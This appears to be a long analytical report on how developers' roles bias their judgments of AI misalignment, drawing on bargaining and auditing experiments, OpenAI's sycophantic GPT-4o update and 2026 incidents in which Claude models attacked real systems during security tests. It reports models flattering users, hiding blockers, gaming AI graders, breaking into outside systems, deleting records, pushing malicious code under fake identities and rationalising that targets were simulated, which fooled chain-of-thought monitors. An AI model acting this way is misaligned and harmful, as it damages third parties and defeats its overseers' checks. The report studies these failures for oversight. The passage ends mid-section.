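Better records would make it easier to test for licensing. Outsiders could compile a company's major releases and policy decisions, including unannounced ones, and judge whether each was a concession on safety without knowing what came before it. Licensing predicts more concessions soon after a costly safety measure than at other times, and consistency predicts fewer. Suppose they found six concessions among 20 decisions made within a month of such a measure, and three among 20 made at other times. The pattern would fit licensing, but chance would often produce a gap that large.

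Even if concessions regularly followed safety announcements, the announcements wouldn't necessarily have caused them. Merritt, Effron and colleagues (2012), in *The strategic pursuit of moral credentials*, found that people who expected to do something that might look racist first tried to show that they weren't racist. Similarly, a company might make a safety announcement because it had already planned a concession. A major launch could also lead to both in the same month.

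An experiment could rule out these explanations. Researchers would randomly assign half of a group of developers to read an accurate account of sacrifices their own company had made for safety, and the other half to read a neutral company history. All the developers would then read transcripts from a model with a planted fault and say first whether the model was misaligned, then whether they would release it. If those who had read about the sacrifices missed the fault more often, the account would be acting as a credential. If they found the fault just as often but chose to release the model more often, it would be acting as credit. If consistency were the stronger effect, they would be more cautious than the other half. To test the role of an audience, researchers would tell some developers in each half that outside reviewers would see their names and verdicts.

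The researchers would need almost a thousand developers to detect an effect of 0.18 in the simplest version of the experiment, with one judgment from each developer and no test of the audience. They could use fewer if each developer judged several models.

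## Experiments on sincere but self-serving judgment

Neither fading nor licensing explains why the engineer sincerely excused the four transcripts because the model was his own company's. Psychologists study this kind of error by giving people identical evidence and putting them on different sides. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes an early example from 1979. Researchers told people that someone who worked seven hours had earned $25, and asked what someone who worked ten hours should get. People who had worked the ten hours themselves said $35.24 on average, compared with $30.29 when another person had worked them.

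Nobody can prove that an opinion about fair pay is wrong, so in later experiments researchers asked people to predict a fact and paid them if they got it right.

### One injury case, two predictions

*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995) used a real Texas case in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. Law and public policy students worked in pairs, one as the motorcyclist and one as the driver. Both received the same 27 pages of evidence and knew the other had them too. The researchers told them that a judge had read the same material and decided on an award. *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions* (Landeo, 2014) and *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) both describe this design.

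Before bargaining, each student guessed the judge's award and named a settlement they considered fair. A guess within $5,000 of the award earned a $1 bonus. The other side never saw the answers, so nobody could gain by exaggerating. The pair then had 30 minutes to settle. Each five-minute round without a deal cost both sides $5,000 in legal fees, and if they did not settle, the judge's award of $30,560 applied. Every $10,000 in the case was worth one real dollar.

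Some students learned their role before reading the file, and the rest only after reading it and answering both questions. Landeo reports that when students knew their roles first, those playing the motorcyclist predicted significantly higher awards and named significantly higher fair settlements than those playing the driver. These pairs also settled less often and took longer than the other pairs. Landeo gives no figures, but *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* (Stark and Milyavsky, 2019) gives some for a 1993 experiment with the same case and 160 students. The two sides' predictions differed by $14,527 on average, almost half of the actual award, and their views of a fair settlement differed by $17,709.

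According to the hypothesis Autor describes, the timing matters because it is easier to process information in a biased way than to change an existing unbiased estimate. In the file, the driver admits drinking earlier that day, but the evidence on whether he was impaired conflicts. A student who already represents the motorcyclist may take the admission as close to proof and skim the rest. A student who has not yet been assigned a side has no reason to favour either reading, and forms an estimate that reflects both. If that student is later assigned to the motorcyclist, they already have an unbiased estimate, which is harder to change.

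Students who made their predictions before they had a role could not favor that role, so, as expected, their predictions diverged less. They also reached agreement more often, which is more informative because by the time they bargained, they had the same roles and the same money at stake as everyone else.

Biased predictions can block a settlement. Suppose the motorcyclist expects an award of $40,000, the driver expects $25,000, and going to the judge would cost each of them $5,000. The motorcyclist will refuse anything below $35,000 and the driver will refuse to pay more than $30,000, so no settlement satisfies both. If both expected $32,000, they would both accept any settlement between $27,000 and $37,000.

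Earlier experiments had found that pairs with very different predictions settled less often. But stubbornness, rather than the predictions themselves, might have led people both to make extreme predictions and to refuse to compromise. Changing when people learned their role made that explanation much less plausible.

*Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) reports a replication of the experiment in a computer laboratory. People again settled less often when they knew their role before reading, and how they weighed the legal arguments accounted for the entire drop. But the effect was substantially smaller than in the original, and a Bayesian analysis, which compares how well rival hypotheses fit the data, favoured the hypothesis of no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still called the replication a success. A more cautious conclusion is that the direction of the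 effect on settlements held up but its size is uncertain.

### How quickly a role takes hold

The evidence that roles change predictions is stronger than the evidence about settlements. In *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020), law students held mock Supreme Court arguments about an insider trading case. Each group of three had a lawyer for the government, a lawyer for the defendant and a justice, with roles assigned effectively at random. Afterwards, the students anonymously predicted who would win in the real court. More than 50% of the government's lawyers predicted a government victory, compared with less than 20% of the defendant's lawyers. The percentage for justices was in between.

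In most classes, this happened within 40 minutes of the students receiving their roles. The gap was no larger in a class whose students had known their roles for five days, but that class also read a longer extract from the lower court's decision, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra time. In two of the semesters, half of the students saw a reminder that they were no longer advocates and should answer as neutral observers, but it had no detectable effect.

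Spamann also explains how an experiment can reveal bias when nobody knows the right answer. If random assignment to a side changes people's predictions, at least some of those predictions must be wrong. But we can't tell from the difference which ones are wrong. The government's lawyers may have been too confident while the defendant's were accurate, or the reverse. A test of AI developers could avoid this problem by using a model with a planted fault.

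### Experts who believed they had been hired

Daniel Murrie and colleagues found in 2013 that forensic experts, who have more experience than law students and professional standards to follow, also favoured the side they thought they were working for. The experts, whose assessments can affect how courts treat offenders, scored identical case files, but some believed the prosecution had hired them and others believed the defence had. The bias was larger on scoring instruments that left more to the expert's judgment.

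The difference between instruments makes sense if bias affects scores mainly when experts have to interpret the evidence. Experts for either side will report much the same number of convictions for a person. Rating the person's remorse requires interpretation, and a sincere expert can interpret the same sentence from an interview in two ways.

An evaluation of an AI model can include both precise and ambiguous measures. The software team can count how often the model changed a file it was told to leave alone, and two people who read the logs should agree on the number. They could easily disagree about whether the model "intended to deceive", and an engineer's role would have the most influence on that judgment. But the count may not show why the model changed the file, which is what the team most wants to know.

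### Auditors and their clients

An auditor checks a company's accounts for the benefit of outsiders but is paid by the company. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms five hypothetical cases that accounting rules did not clearly settle. Half of the auditors read that the company in question had hired them as its external auditor, and the other half that they were working for an outsider considering investing in it.

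Auditors working for the company approved its accounting in 29% of cases, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. The effect size was about d = 0.37 (95% confidence interval roughly 0.03 to 0.71), so the true effect could be trivial or large. The auditors' own valuations also favoured the company slightly more when it was the client, but this difference was not statistically significant.

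On the other hand, the experiment did little to encourage bias. The client was imaginary and no fee depended on the answer. The consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", and the participants had recently moved from Arthur Andersen, a firm that closed after its conviction for obstructing justice. Several said they worried that its fate would reflect badly on them. People on guard against bias in this way might show less of it than usual.

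It is impossible to tell from the auditors' answers whether they believed them. Moore and colleagues examined that question in two further experiments, with participants who were not professional auditors. In one, 112 people took part in groups of four, as the buyer or seller of a company or as an agent advising one of them. Each agent gave a public valuation, which both buyer and seller saw, and a private one, which only the researchers saw. For the private valuation, the researchers asked for an impartial figure and paid the agent $3 extra if it came within $3 million of a valuation by eight professors of accounting and finance.

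The agents' private valuations were biased as well. Agents who were knowingly exaggerating in public should have stopped in private, where they were paid not to exaggerate, so Moore and colleagues concluded that participants believed their own biased assessments.

Students offered €100 for accurately predicting the ruling in a simulated criminal case still favoured the side they had been assigned, prosecution or defence. Stark and Milyavsky describe this experiment, from Engel and Glöckner's *Role Induced Bias in Court* (2014). It suggests that the bias seen with smaller payments was not only due to their being too small to make people careful.

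Researchers disagree about whether self-interest causes the bias. Someone who has spent half an hour arguing for a high price can recall the arguments for it more easily than those against. People may also adjust their beliefs to fit what they have already said, to avoid feeling like hypocrites. Spamann prefers the term "role-induced bias", partly because Engel and Glöckner found that the bias persisted after the role ended, when people no longer had any motive to distort. If that is right, paying the engineer the same bonus whether or not the model ships would not be enough to correct his reading of the transcripts, because he has spent months explaining to colleagues why his training method should work, and those explanations would still come to mind first.

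### People who don't see their bias, and people who approve of it

Pronin, Lin and Ross gave the name "bias blind spot" in 2002 to people's tendency to see bias in others more readily than in themselves. The bargaining experiments contain a good example. In an unsuccessful attempt to reduce the bias, the researchers told some participants about it before they negotiated. According to Babcock and colleagues, these participants expected the other side to be biased but seemed to think that they were immune. (Asking people to list the weaknesses in their own case worked much better.)

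*People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning* (Cusimano and Lombrozo, 2023) found that people don't always try to correct a bias they recognize in themselves. Convincing developers that they have a bias may therefore not be enough to make them try to correct it, even if, as the blind spot suggests, they want to be objective.

In the first two studies, 347 people in the United States considered statements such as "God exists" and "people have free will". They rated their evidence for each statement, said whether they believed it, and rated its moral value, meaning whether believing it would make them a better or more useful person even if it were false or they had no evidence for it. When people thought their evidence did not favour a statement, they believed it 17% of the time, compared with 43% for the fifth of statements with the highest moral value. They generally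 felt justified in those beliefs. Practical benefits, such as an easier life, made no such difference once moral value was taken into account.

People might believe in God without evidence and still be strict about data, so another study used a question that data could answer. Each participant read about one of two Houston surveys of restaurant tipping that used very similar methods. One had found that ethnic minorities tipped less than white people, and the other had found no difference. Cusimano and Lombrozo expected people to judge the first survey more harshly once they knew its result, because wrongly accepting it could do more harm, and participants did so. They also recognized that moral concerns had influenced them, and thought they had reasoned as they should. In a further study, people attributed no more moral bias to others than to themselves, so the blind spot had disappeared.

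This awareness has limits. *Self-Awareness Processes in Motivated Reasoning* (McKenna, 2024) reports six studies, some of which asked people to judge ballots in a simulated political count. People often underreported how much their wishes had influenced them, though those with the strongest bias tended to report more of it. The results may differ because people admit to a bias more readily when they think it is legitimate, and few would think it legitimate to miscount votes.

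Many developers could defend their bias. Suppose the engineer believes that the model will help small hospitals fix software they can't afford to replace. He may know that this belief makes him more willing to accept the innocent explanation of the four transcripts, and think that a decent person should give a useful product the benefit of the doubt. Training him to notice his bias wouldn't help unless he were first persuaded that it is a fault.

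His attitude reflects the reasonable idea that a product's benefits should affect the decision to release it. If he thinks there is a 20% chance that the model deceives its users, he can argue openly that helping hospitals is worth that risk. But if he lets the benefits lower his estimate and writes 5% in the safety case, the executives who read it will weigh the benefits a second time, against a risk he has already discounted.

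Moral motives could also help explain the bias towards alarm that Summerfield and colleagues suspect. Cusimano and Lombrozo argue that people demand less evidence for beliefs they consider morally safe than for risky ones, and a developer who fears releasing a dangerous system may find it safer to believe that a model is misaligned. The direction of a developer's error therefore depends on which mistake they think would be worse, as well as on whether they think their work is good.

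### How well the experiments match model evaluation

Self-serving judgment has better experimental support than ethical fading or moral licensing. In the emissions experiments, researchers assigned a penalty and inferred that people had stopped seeing an ethical question. In experiments on roles, researchers assign the suspected cause, the role, and measure the judgment itself, which is what matters for recognizing misalignment. Different research groups have found the bias in bargainers, law students, forensic experts and auditors. If opinions in Spamann's classes followed a bell curve, the gap between the two sides' lawyers would equal a d of at least 0.8, whereas Kuper and Bott's corrected average for licensing was at most 0.18. The figures for roles have not been similarly corrected, and the weak settlement result in the replication suggests they could shrink.

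| Feature | In the experiments | In model evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous evidence | A collision nobody saw; accounting questions without a clear rule | Transcripts that fit either deception or poor instructions |
| An assigned role | One side of a dispute, or a client | A job with the model's developer |
| Discretion in scoring | Open predictions and valuations; loose scoring instruments | Deciding what counts as deceptive or harmful |
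| Duration of the role | Usually less than a day | Months or years |
| Source of the evidence | A complete file from the researchers | Tests that developers design and run |
| Who judges | Mostly individuals | Teams, often with reviewers |
| Cost of an error | A few dollars, or nothing | Harm to users and to the company |

The first three features match well, but the other four could make developers more or less biased than the people in the experiments. Teams may catch an individual's mistake, although colleagues at the same company may have the same bias. A serious failure would hurt the company, which gives developers a much stronger reason to be accurate than the $1 bonus in the experiments.

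Developers also choose where to work, whereas the experiments assigned sides at random. Spamann cites a study in which practising lawyers' predictions favoured their own clients, but lawyers may take cases because they already think them strong. Likewise, people may join an AI company because they have good reasons to trust its methods. Some of their confidence in its models would then come from those reasons rather than from their role as developers.

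The most worrying difference is probably that developers gather the evidence themselves. Autor's lecture notes describe a 2003 experiment in which people interrogated suspects about a mock theft. The researchers told some interrogators that 80% of suspects were guilty and others that only 20% were. This changed whom the interrogators believed, and it may also have changed the interviews. People who only heard recordings judged 40% of suspects guilty when the interrogator had expected guilt and 30% when the interrogator had expected innocence, a difference just short of statistical significance. If developers' expectations similarly affect the questions they ask a model, even an impartial reader of the transcripts could reach the wrong verdict.

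## OpenAI's release of a flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025

Developers can affect the evidence about a model before anyone reads a transcript. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that it had trained partly on users' approval. It had also relied on users' approval to decide that the update was ready. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear, and OpenAI withdrew it within days.

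The flattery was a case of misalignment because OpenAI had instructed the model not to behave this way. Fortune reported that the company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly ruled out sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

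### From training to rollback

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short post from 29 April, attributes the update's flattery to training that focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI's longer account of 2 May describes the decision to release the update in detail.

OpenAI trained the update with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes responses, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. The signals reflect whether a response is, for example, correct, safe and popular with users. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial in separate tests, but OpenAI later believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

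*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that engineers created many versions of the update and kept the handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety. OpenAI then compared these versions in A/B tests, which give different versions to different users. Four employees said that users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

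| Review step | What it checked | Result for the update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide | Among the highest scores |
| A/B tests | Thumbs up or down, side-by-side preferences, usage | Users liked it |
| Expert testing | How the model felt in conversation | Some testers felt it was slightly off |

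The two accounts differ on what the expert testers said. OpenAI wrote that the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the update too eager to validate users and keep them talking, and that it created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both could be true if the team's discussion never became a formal finding. The difference matters because managers can dismiss a vague feeling more easily than a named fault.

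OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update only because of the testers' subjective reactions. It launched the update, citing the positive signals from users, and finished the rollout on 25 April. That day Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote on X that the update had improved the model's personality. His post was publicity, but it is consistent with OpenAI's leaders sincerely believing that the update was good.

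Users complained immediately. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, the model said it had potential. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

### How approval can produce flattery

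When reward signals conflict, their weights determine which kind of answer training favours. Consider an honest and a flattering reply to someone with a bad business plan. Imagine that, on a scale from 0 to 1, the primary signal rates the honest reply 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal rates them 0.5 and 0.9. If w is the share of the weight on users' approval, the honest reply leads by:

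(1 − w) × 0.2 − w × 0.4 = 0.2 − 0.6w

The honest reply scores higher as long as w, the weight on approval, is below one third. Suppose three changes to the training each move 15% of the weight to approval. Any one alone leaves the honest reply ahead by 0.11, so each change looks safe when tested separately. Together they raise w to 45%, which puts the flattering reply ahead by 0.07. The numbers are invented, but they show how changes that seem harmless separately could together produce flattery, as OpenAI thought had happened.

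How much people reward flattery depends on who is judging and what they are judging. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, compared the preferred and rejected answers in three datasets. In a dataset of crowdworkers' judgments, the preferred answer was more agreeable 35.5% of the time and less agreeable 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare models, and 1.5 points in a dataset with annotators from five countries.

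These gaps were often largest where agreement was appropriate, so approval doesn't just reflect a taste for flattery. But the gap was still 23.4 points when Chatbot Arena users made invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters. Like Chatbot Arena users, ChatGPT users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down are judging replies to their own messages, so Chatbot Arena is probably the best guide of the three to the signal OpenAI added.

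Much of the flattery may come from earlier stages of training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr et al., 2026) tested three open models after each stage and found that most of their sycophancy was present before preference training. Preference training increased it in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points in those four. If GPT-4o was similar, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal would help explain the increase in its sycophancy in April, but not the sycophancy it already had.

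### The same approval as evidence for release

The A/B tests also measured approval, so they could not correct this error. If users like flattery, training on their approval will increase it, and a test based on their approval will show the increase as an improvement. OpenAI also chose HH over the other candidates partly because of user approval, and picking the most popular of several otherwise similar versions tends to select the one that flatters most.

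The good A/B result was a small reason to suspect flattery. OpenAI instead treated it as a reason to discount the expert testers' unease, which also made flattery more likely. Suppose OpenAI had put the chance that the update was too flattering at 10%, and that users like 90% of overly flattering updates and 60% of others. The good result should then have raised the estimate to 14%. If expert testers feel that something is off in half of overly flattering updates and a fifth of others, their unease should have raised it further, to 29%.

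After the rollback, OpenAI said it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. This may help if people tire of praise. But people in the A/B test were also more likely to return to HH each day, so measuring approval over a longer period might not reveal the problem.

### Why OpenAI launched it anyway

One explanation for the launch is that none of OpenAI's release evaluations tracked sycophancy. OpenAI confirmed this gap, although its researchers were studying related problems. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, so OpenAI could have had one too. But some testers had noticed a problem without a formal test, and a bad score might not have stopped the launch, since OpenAI used its existing evaluations for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block releases.

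The company also gave more weight to numbers than to qualitative warnings, according to both its own account and the employees' accounts. It is less clear that this was unreasonable at the time. If testers feel uneasy about most updates, a company that always deferred to them would release very little. How much weight their reaction deserved depends on how often earlier warnings had proved right, which neither of OpenAI's accounts reports.

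Both failures make more sense if OpenAI did not treat flattery as a safety matter. The safety tests that could block a launch focused mostly on malicious users, and OpenAI admitted that its review of general behaviour was less formal. After the rollback, OpenAI also changed how it described sycophantic conversations. It wrote on 29 April that they could be uncomfortable, unsettling and distressing, but on 2 May it called them a safety concern and mentioned mental health and emotional over-reliance.

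Some people at OpenAI had recognized the danger earlier. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that employees debated the use of the company's technology by emotionally vulnerable people in 2020. In March 2025, Altman received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, and he asked colleagues to investigate. The release process gave staff little reason to apply this knowledge to a personality update. That resembles ethical fading, but the published accounts do not show whether the people who approved the launch thought about harm to users.

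Commercial interest is the hardest explanation to test. By April 2025, the product team treated the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT as an important measure, and HH did well on it. That gave staff a motive, but it doesn't show that they would have interpreted the results differently without one. People who cared only about users could also have taken return visits as a sign that the product was useful, which is how OpenAI's spokesperson explained the measure. The quick rollback is weak evidence against commercial bias, because by then the complaints were also bad for business.

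The published evidence therefore supports three of the explanations, which are compatible, but it can't separate commercial bias from ordinary trust in numbers, because in April 2025 both the numbers and the company's interests favoured a launch. A more revealing case would be an update that users like but that scores badly on a test for a specific fault. Looking for reasons to discount the bad score would suggest commercial bias, since people who simply trust numbers more than impressions should take it seriously.

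When OpenAI rolled back the update, it described the version it restored as more balanced. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version, from late March, was one of those Altman had called too "sycophant-y", and that OpenAI wanted to keep its gains in maths, science and coding. If so, the company recognized the fault and chose to tolerate it. GPT-4o remained the default until August. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including three who died. The April update was available for only a few days, so it is unlikely to account for most of them.

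OpenAI wrote the main account of the decision a week after the launch, when it knew the outcome, and hindsight can make vague unease look like a clear warning. The account also discusses causes that new procedures could fix but leaves out commercial pressure, which the company had an interest in omitting and may sincerely have overlooked. The Times interviews help check this account, although some employees spoke with OpenAI's approval and others anonymously.

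Legal proceedings may produce better evidence. In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI for records on sycophancy and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). Eight states have also sued the company over ChatGPT's safety, according to Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant*. Internal messages from the days before the launch could show whether anyone explicitly warned managers about flattery, and how those managers responded.

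### What OpenAI changed

In May 2025, OpenAI committed to treating problems with behaviour, including hallucination, deception, reliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. The company also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give expert testing more weight, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and publish known limitations with each update.

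OpenAI's later models seem to flatter less. PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, an article on a Hungarian technology site, relays OpenAI's figures for GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o in August 2025. In targeted tests, sycophantic answers fell from 14.5% to under 6%. In early measurements of real use, they fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported that, after an update that October, 65–80% fewer responses fell short of the company's standards for replying to people in distress.

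These results have some outside support. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the non-profit Common Sense Media, found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns over long conversations. But better training alone could have produced all these improvements, so they don't show that a tester's warning now has more influence on a launch.

Commercial pressure also continued. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users and linked to a memo with a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. In March 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 to reduce what it called "teaser-style phrasing", such as cliffhangers at the end of answers, TechRound reported. This fault was milder than flattery, but it also reached users before OpenAI corrected it.

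The release of GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November 2026 was a better test of the commitment. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* disclosed that in two tests the models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this behaviour "blocker deception". Deception was on the 2025 list of possible reasons to block a launch, and this time OpenAI had measured the problem. It released the models anyway, with instructions in its coding agent, Codex, that substantially reduce the omissions.

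That decision could be reasonable, because the models performed about as well as their predecessor on most other alignment tests, and not every real fault is serious enough to stop a launch. OpenAI was also more open about the problem than it had been in April 2025. But delaying a launch because of behaviour alone would be stronger evidence than disclosure that the commitment works.

Developers could also repeat the original mistake by training models on approval from AI systems instead of users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model using an AI judge. The model agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often when the judge's instructions emphasized values such as supportiveness and empathy than when the instructions suppressed them. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Astra is very good at pursuing what an AI grader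 will rate highly, which may differ from what the user wants. If a developer used similar AI judges for training and for release tests, a model that had learned to produce what they rate highly would score well on both.

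## How Anthropic and outside bodies read Claude's unauthorized actions in 2026

Outside researchers could not check how OpenAI had interpreted its tests of the GPT-4o update, because only OpenAI had the full results. They were better able to check a developer's interpretation in 2026, after Anthropic's Claude models attacked real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute each analysed some of the same runs. Anthropic also published several accounts of its incidents, which show how and why its interpretation changed.

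### What the models did

The most serious incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden data. Testers use these exercises to measure hacking ability, so they switch off the safeguards that would normally block an attack.

| Disclosed | Model | What it did | Internet access |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 30 | Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's database | Open by mistake |
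| July 30 | Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | Open by mistake |
| July 30 | Internal research model | Broke into outsiders' accounts, then stopped when it realized they were real | Open by mistake |
| August 4 | Mythos 5 | Submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake identities to press for its approval | Open on purpose |
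| September 9 | Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Open by mistake |

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers the four incidents in which Claude accidentally had internet access. The same outside partner built all four exercises, and the instructions told Claude that it had no internet access. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner.

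UK AISI's *Incident Report*, disclosed on August 4, describes 122 runs of one exercise across several models. Ten runs included unauthorized action against real people or organisations, and nine of those were among Mythos 5's 43 runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in the worst of them, the model first tried permitted methods, then targeted a project whose developer had nothing to do with the test. When a reviewer objected to the code, the model called the problem an honest mistake and tried to add the malicious part again. The developer never accepted the malicious code, and UK AISI found no resulting harm.

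Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) described more cases. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions on data and web access. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the earlier incidents.

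### From misconfiguration to misalignment

On July 30, Anthropic described its first three incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. The models had regularly called the internet a simulation in their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes while it works. Anthropic concluded that the models had attacked real targets by mistake.

This was a plausible reading, since the model had been told in its instructions that there was no internet access. But a model would write that its targets were simulated whether it had honestly misunderstood its situation or had talked itself into a convenient conclusion, so the statement alone isn't enough to tell which happened.

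In an August 10 letter published by the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026), 22 members of the House of Representatives noted that Anthropic's classification appeared to depend on the models' written reasoning, although the company's own research had found that such reasoning often omits what drives a model's behaviour. They asked whether Anthropic had tested the models' stated belief in any other way.

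In its August 24 reply to Congress, Anthropic called the incidents "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals", according to Calvin's list of the company's actions, which Mowshowitz reproduces. Casar (2026), responding on September 2, quotes another part of the reply, in which Anthropic said Mythos 5 had correctly recognized that publishing its package would be an attack if the environment were real, but had "nonetheless convinced itself that it was still in a simulation". Anthropic had therefore already seen important evidence of biased reasoning when it gave Congress the more innocent explanation.

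Anthropic still says that the models pursued nothing beyond the exercises they were given. But misalignment also includes acting in ways a developer would not approve, which the sentence about goals does not cover. Many readers in Congress would have taken that sentence to mean that alignment was not the problem.

Anthropic abandoned that position within a week. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), dated August 31, attributed the incidents to poor operational security and two alignment failures: motivated reasoning about whether the environment was real, and a willingness to cause harm to finish a narrow task. Ethan Perez, a researcher at the company, reportedly said in public that the letter's wording was a mistake and did not reflect Anthropic's best understanding of the incidents. On September 9, Anthropic explicitly withdrew its July interpretation, saying it should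 not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

By then its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points midway through the incident with edited evidence. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but acted much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

They also showed individual results from the incident to fresh copies of Mythos 5 without the earlier context, and these copies were much more likely to recognize signs of a real system. This resembles asking the engineer to read the four transcripts without knowing whose model produced them, because a fresh copy has no unfinished attack to justify. But the fresh copies also had not been told that there was no internet access, which could explain part of the difference.

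The findings were less damning for the other two models. Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the attack was allowed as part of the exercise, and it attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorized. The internal research model originally stopped once it realized its targets were real, but in most reruns it kept attacking. None of these incidents would have happened without the misconfiguration, but it explains Mythos 5's behaviour least well.

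### What the transcript searches could find

Anthropic could only interpret incidents it had found. It began reviewing transcripts on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which Anthropic thought Claude could have reached the internet. It missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Anthropic discovered the omission in August while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator, and found the fourth incident, which had happened in January, in the missed set.

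Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, to Claude for review. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

A search like the first one is weakest where developers are most mistaken. If they wrongly believe a test is sealed off from the internet, they have no reason to monitor it for attacks on real systems or to include it in a later search for such attacks. The second search largely avoided this problem by covering far more than the tests Anthropic already suspected.

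But the second search was also limited, because the initial scan would have discarded any transcripts in which the software team's model altered its checks without connecting to the internet. The result is therefore good evidence about attacks on outside systems but little evidence about other kinds of misalignment.

The search also relied on Claude to recognize the incidents. Anthropic found that its monitors that read a model's chain of thought would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. The large search did find that attack, which is reassuring, but four known incidents are too few to establish how reliably the search finds incidents. A search with a 50% chance of finding each incident would find all four about 6% of the time. The four may also have been unusually easy to find, since Anthropic had already found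 them once.

The Institute discovered its incident without relying on transcripts. On July 28, its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems and contained the incident within about an hour. Records of network traffic show where data went, regardless of how the model explained its actions. Casar asked whether anyone had collected and reviewed such records for Anthropic's tests. Anthropic acknowledged in its August 31 post that it had monitored some high-risk tests in real time but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

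iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the Institute has since scanned around 40,000 of its old transcripts for similar behaviour it might have missed.

### Two reports on the same UK runs

The Institute had deliberately connected its exercise to the internet, so an accidental connection could not explain what Mythos 5 did there. But The Record quotes the Institute as saying that its own design choices had "to some degree" enabled the behaviour. XenoSpectrum reports that some instructions mistakenly ruled out the part of the network that the intended solution required.

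On October 23, Anthropic and the Institute each published an analysis of these runs. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports the Institute's experiments. During a long task, a model writes summaries of its earlier work. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the developer was a real person outside the exercise, and let the model continue in a simulation. They also asked it directly about the attack.

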